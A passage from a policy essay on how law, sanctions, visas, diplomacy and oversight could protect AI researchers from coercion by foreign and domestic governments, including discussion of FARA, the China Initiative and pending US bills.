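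A researcher who gives in to threats may face criminal charges. If she agrees to carry out a foreign officer's small requests in California, she could be an unregistered agent under section 951. American courts generally accept duress as a defence only if someone threatened imminent death or serious injury, so a threat to her father's pension wouldn't count. Prosecutors can decline to charge her, but she can't know beforehand whether they will. A written policy of not prosecuting people who promptly report such minor help would give her a reason to come forward.

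### Britain's broader law

Britain's National Security Act 2023 fits this kind of harassment better. Its offence of foreign interference covers coercion of any kind, including damaging someone's reputation, causing them financial loss, or threatening to do either. The offender must act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one, and must intend a harmful effect or be reckless about causing it. One such effect is interfering with a particular person's human rights in Britain, such as free expression. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

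Someone who forged debts in an engineer's name to silence her at a foreign state's request could therefore commit this offence without touching her. The Act also makes a link to a foreign power an aggravating factor in sentencing for other crimes, so prosecutors can charge ordinary harassment and seek a longer sentence.

The law still requires evidence of a link to a foreign power. It covers people who know, or reasonably ought to know, that they are acting for one, which makes it harder for a hired stalker to plead ignorance. In October 2025 Dylan Earl, whom Russia's Wagner Group had recruited through Telegram, was sentenced to 17 years for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse with links to Ukraine. That attack left a burnt building and a record of his messages, much more evidence than a run of silent phone calls to an engineer would leave.

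### Bills in Congress

Two bills would do the most to extend American law, and neither appears to have passed by early December 2026. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced the Stop Transnational Repression Act on 14 July 2026. It would define transnational repression in the criminal code and, according to Curtis's office, add up to ten years to a sentence. It would also put the Justice Department and FBI in charge of the federal response, require annual figures and lead to a strategy for investigating repression that uses AI, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Stop Transnational Repression Act of 2026 (S.4967)*.

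The Transnational Repression Policy Act is older and concentrates on help and coordination. Senators introduced their version in July 2025 and House members theirs in August, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Transnational Repression Policy Act (H.R.4829/S.2525)*. The bill would require two departments to publish a toolkit for targets within 270 days of its becoming law, according to PolicyRisk's *Transnational Repression Policy Act*. It also provides for training officials. Freedom House's *Request to Mark Up the Transnational Repression Policy Act* (2026) records that 35 organisations asked the relevant committees to take up the bill in March 2026. Lawmakers were still calling for such legislation on 9 October, according to Webindia123's *US lawmakers push bill against China-linked transnational repression* (2026). Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends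 on 3 January 2027 must start again.

*State-Level Legislation on Transnational Repression in the United States* (Vaughan, Bromund and Rawls, 2026) reports that individual states are also acting. California matters most because so many AI staff live there. In October 2025 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to train police to recognise transnational repression, arguing that fixed definitions would make the state's own training less flexible.

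The definitions are the main problem for AI staff too. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* (2026) quotes several definitions that centre on dissent, and notes a debate over whether the victim must have some national connection to the government responsible. Suppose Russia threatens an American-born engineer to get her passwords. She is not a dissident and has no Russian relatives, so a law written for exiles might not cover her, though the stalking law would still apply. Congress could avoid this gap by defining the crime by what the foreign government does, regardless of the victim's politics or origin.

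### Sanctions

The United States can sanction foreign officials whom its courts will never try. The Congressional Research Service lists 18 Saudi nationals whom the Treasury sanctioned over Khashoggi's murder. In March 2025 the US government sanctioned Hong Kong officials who had used security laws to intimidate 19 activists abroad. By December 2024 it had restricted visas for more than 100 people, including relatives, under a policy against officials who pursue dissidents overseas.

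A visa ban may worry a senior official who wants to send his daughter to an American university, but it will mean little to a county policeman who visits an engineer's parents to pressure them, even if he is identified. The visa ban policy also covers only "counter-dissident activities", so banning people who make threats to obtain trade secrets would need a new policy or a different legal basis.

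Another law is already broad enough to cover AI staff, because the victims don't have to be dissidents. Since 1981 it has required the United States to stop arms sales to any country that the president finds is engaged in a consistent pattern of intimidating or harassing people in America. No president had used this power by October 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Stopping sales would not affect China or Russia, which buy no American weapons. A president is unlikely to use the law against a customer such as Saudi Arabia, because losing those sales could affect that country.

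### Visas for threatened relatives

American immigration law offers little help to a foreign engineer whose parents are under pressure. An H-1B work visa lets her bring only her husband and children under 21. She can sponsor her parents or a brother for permanent residence only after she becomes a US citizen, and the brother may then wait well over a decade. Her parents can apply for visitor visas, but a consular officer who suspects they plan to stay will probably refuse.

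Two existing visas show how Congress could help. The U visa is for victims of certain crimes, including stalking and blackmail, who help investigators. An adult can include a spouse and children but not parents, and a limit of 10,000 victims a year, not counting relatives, has produced a backlog of many years. The S visa, for informants in serious criminal and terrorism cases, can cover parents. But only 250 informants can receive one each year, and an engineer's information would have to concern a crime the visa covers.

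A visa scheme for relatives of coerced researchers would be small. If 5 per cent of the 500 to 700 researchers estimated earlier to be exposed through family received credible threats in one year, and each threatened researcher wanted to bring four relatives, the scheme would need 100 to 140 visas. Some people would invent threats to get a visa, so officials would need evidence such as recorded calls or an FBI assessment. They would also have to decide quickly, because a government that learns of an application can stop the family from leaving. A visa therefore helps most before the pressure becomes severe, when there is the least evidence.

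### The dialogue with China

Diplomacy is the only one of these tools that might persuade Chinese officials to stop visiting the parents of researchers. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold talks on AI. The visits could easily be included in such talks, but there is no public sign that either side has raised them.

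The closest precedent is from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

To negotiate any agreement, China would first have to discuss conduct that it denies. Neither China nor the United States would promise to stop recruiting the other's scientists, and the CIA has openly invited Chinese officials to contact it. A narrower promise to leave scientists' relatives alone might be possible, because it would allow both sides to keep spying. China has complained about how American border officers question Chinese students and scholars, so American negotiators could offer fairer treatment at airports in return.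 American diplomats should raise the harassment of relatives in general terms unless a family agrees to be named, because a complaint that identifies a family could prompt the police to visit it again.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative is the strongest reason to be wary of broad measures. The department launched it in November 2018 to pursue theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for China, but later charged academics for not disclosing Chinese grants and posts. Prosecutors arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dropped their case against him a year later, in January 2022.

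In late 2021 MIT Technology Review's reporters counted 77 cases under the initiative. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction figure should be read with caution because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China and could not be tried. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

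For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

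Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey. It also took place when the prosecutions were still in the news and attacks on Asian Americans had risen during the pandemic, so it can't separate the initiative's effect from these other causes. Scientists who think about leaving may not leave, and most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had stayed. But even if the true share who felt unsafe was half the reported figure, it would still be more than a third of these scientists.

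The people most exposed to coercion through their relatives are mostly the same people a broad counterintelligence programme frightens. Such a programme could therefore discourage the reports it depends on, even if all its agents behaved fairly.

It would also be a mistake to stop prosecuting espionage for China. Linwei Ding's conviction shows that prosecutors can win such cases with ordinary trade-secret charges, without a country-specific campaign.

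### Pressure from a researcher's own government

A researcher may have as much to fear from her own government as from a foreign one. Frazier gives the example of Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist who travelled the world to study crops at a time of widespread famine. His foreign contacts made him more valuable as a scientist, but they also made the secret police suspicious of him. By 1929 the Soviet authorities were keeping a record of his activities because they suspected him of plotting with their domestic opponents. The secret police arrested him on a research trip in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

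China now treats some AI researchers as people it could lose. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, reportedly fearing that the travellers might reveal secrets or that America might detain them to gain leverage over Beijing. The following month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Much of this reporting relies on anonymous sources, and advice not to travel is less severe than a ban. Taking away a passport is coercive, but on its own it is a single restriction rather than a series of hostile acts. It would become part of state-directed harassment if officials also kept threatening the researcher to stop her from resigning.

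Democracies can be tempted by similar controls. About 50 of DeepSeek's 200 researchers had spent time at American institutions, and Frazier observes that the United States could have slowed the company by monitoring them and impeding their return to China, though he says he isn't endorsing this. His example shows how easily a government that values researchers as strategic assets could move from protecting them to stopping them from leaving.

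### The September 2026 warning

On 16 September 2026 the US Justice Department published a warning about unregistered foreign agents, which Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), a law firm's alert, quotes. The department wrote that section 951 and the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a disclosure law from 1938, both impose duties on someone who acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government". It said the laws are partly meant to stop foreign governments from using hidden agents and covert funding to influence public debate illegally. Wiley notes that the press release also recognises First Amendment protections, which include free speech.

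In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) reads the warning as a threat to opponents of AI. He quotes its reference to criminal liability for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power". He concludes that anyone who furthers such goals in public, even at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk arrest.

That overstates the law. FARA applies to people who act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal (quoted in Reason, 2026). An AI researcher who argues for slower development because she believes in it is not a foreign agent, even if the argument pleases Beijing. The warning names no protests, so Klippenstein's link to AI is also an inference. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement, in *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), took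 the same warning to be aimed at protests over Iran and Cuba.

The timing still gives AI critics reason to worry. Two days earlier, according to Klippenstein, President Trump had described opposition to AI and data centres as a conspiracy that pleased only China, and had told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In June, Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on opinion about data centres, while accepting that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs. In a July letter, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked the department to examine foreign funding of AI-related advocacy. According to fara.us, a presidential memorandum of September 2025 had already directed FARA enforcement towards non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties. In the podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA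 Announcement?*, the lawyers Aaron and Hickey (2026) discuss the warning as unusual.

Foreign influence is also a real problem. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, says that in 2022 China used fake accounts posing as Texans to stir up opposition to rare-earth plants. ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) cites a report in which Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, found that Russia, China and Iran were amplifying opposition to data centres. But Alethea called the opposition "homegrown", and ScheerPost also cites a survey in which 71 per cent of respondents opposed data centre construction. Foreign accounts can amplify such a movement, but they are very unlikely to have created it.

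FARA's breadth is a more direct risk to AI researchers. A foreign principal can be a company, charity or private individual as well as a government. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit, according to *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), another Wiley alert. He alleged that it had tried to shape American AI policy without registering. FARA exempts purely academic and scientific work, but a researcher who also lobbies for a law can't safely rely on that exemption. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that FARA's text is broad enough to cover ordinary journalism.

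Prosecutors have misused it before. In 1951 they put W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and civil rights campaigner, on trial over his work for a peace group, and the judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. The department's warning is a single announcement to the general public, so it isn't state-directed harassment. Repeated baseless investigations meant to stop a particular researcher from speaking would be state-directed harassment.

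### Oversight of a protection programme

A protection programme would collect much of what a hostile government wants to know, such as where researchers live, when they travel and whom they fear. It would also hold information that their own government might use against them. The body that protects researchers should therefore be separate from the one that investigates them. If an engineer tells her protection officer that she once forwarded a confidential document, an FBI agent should need a court order to see the officer's record of it, unless a life is in immediate danger.

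Frazier recommends transparency and accountability, and suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The board would be a weak choice in its present form. Its legal remit is to review counterterrorism measures, and Trump left it without a quorum when he removed three members in January 2025. Congress would have to widen the board's remit and protect its members from dismissal, or give the task to an inspector general with access to individual files.

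The reviewer should check how many people of each nationality the programme accepts, refuses and refers for investigation. If it offered guards to American executives and mainly security interviews to Chinese engineers, the reviewer might see this in the totals before any individual could prove it. Public reports could give these figures by year for the whole country but not for each company.

Researchers who are refused protection need a quick appeal to someone outside the agency, since a decision six months later is little use to someone who is being followed now. Those accepted should be free to criticise the government, take a job abroad or leave the programme without losing ordinary police protection. When a researcher leaves, the programme should delete her travel records and contacts after a fixed period, unless prosecutors need them for a case against her harassers.
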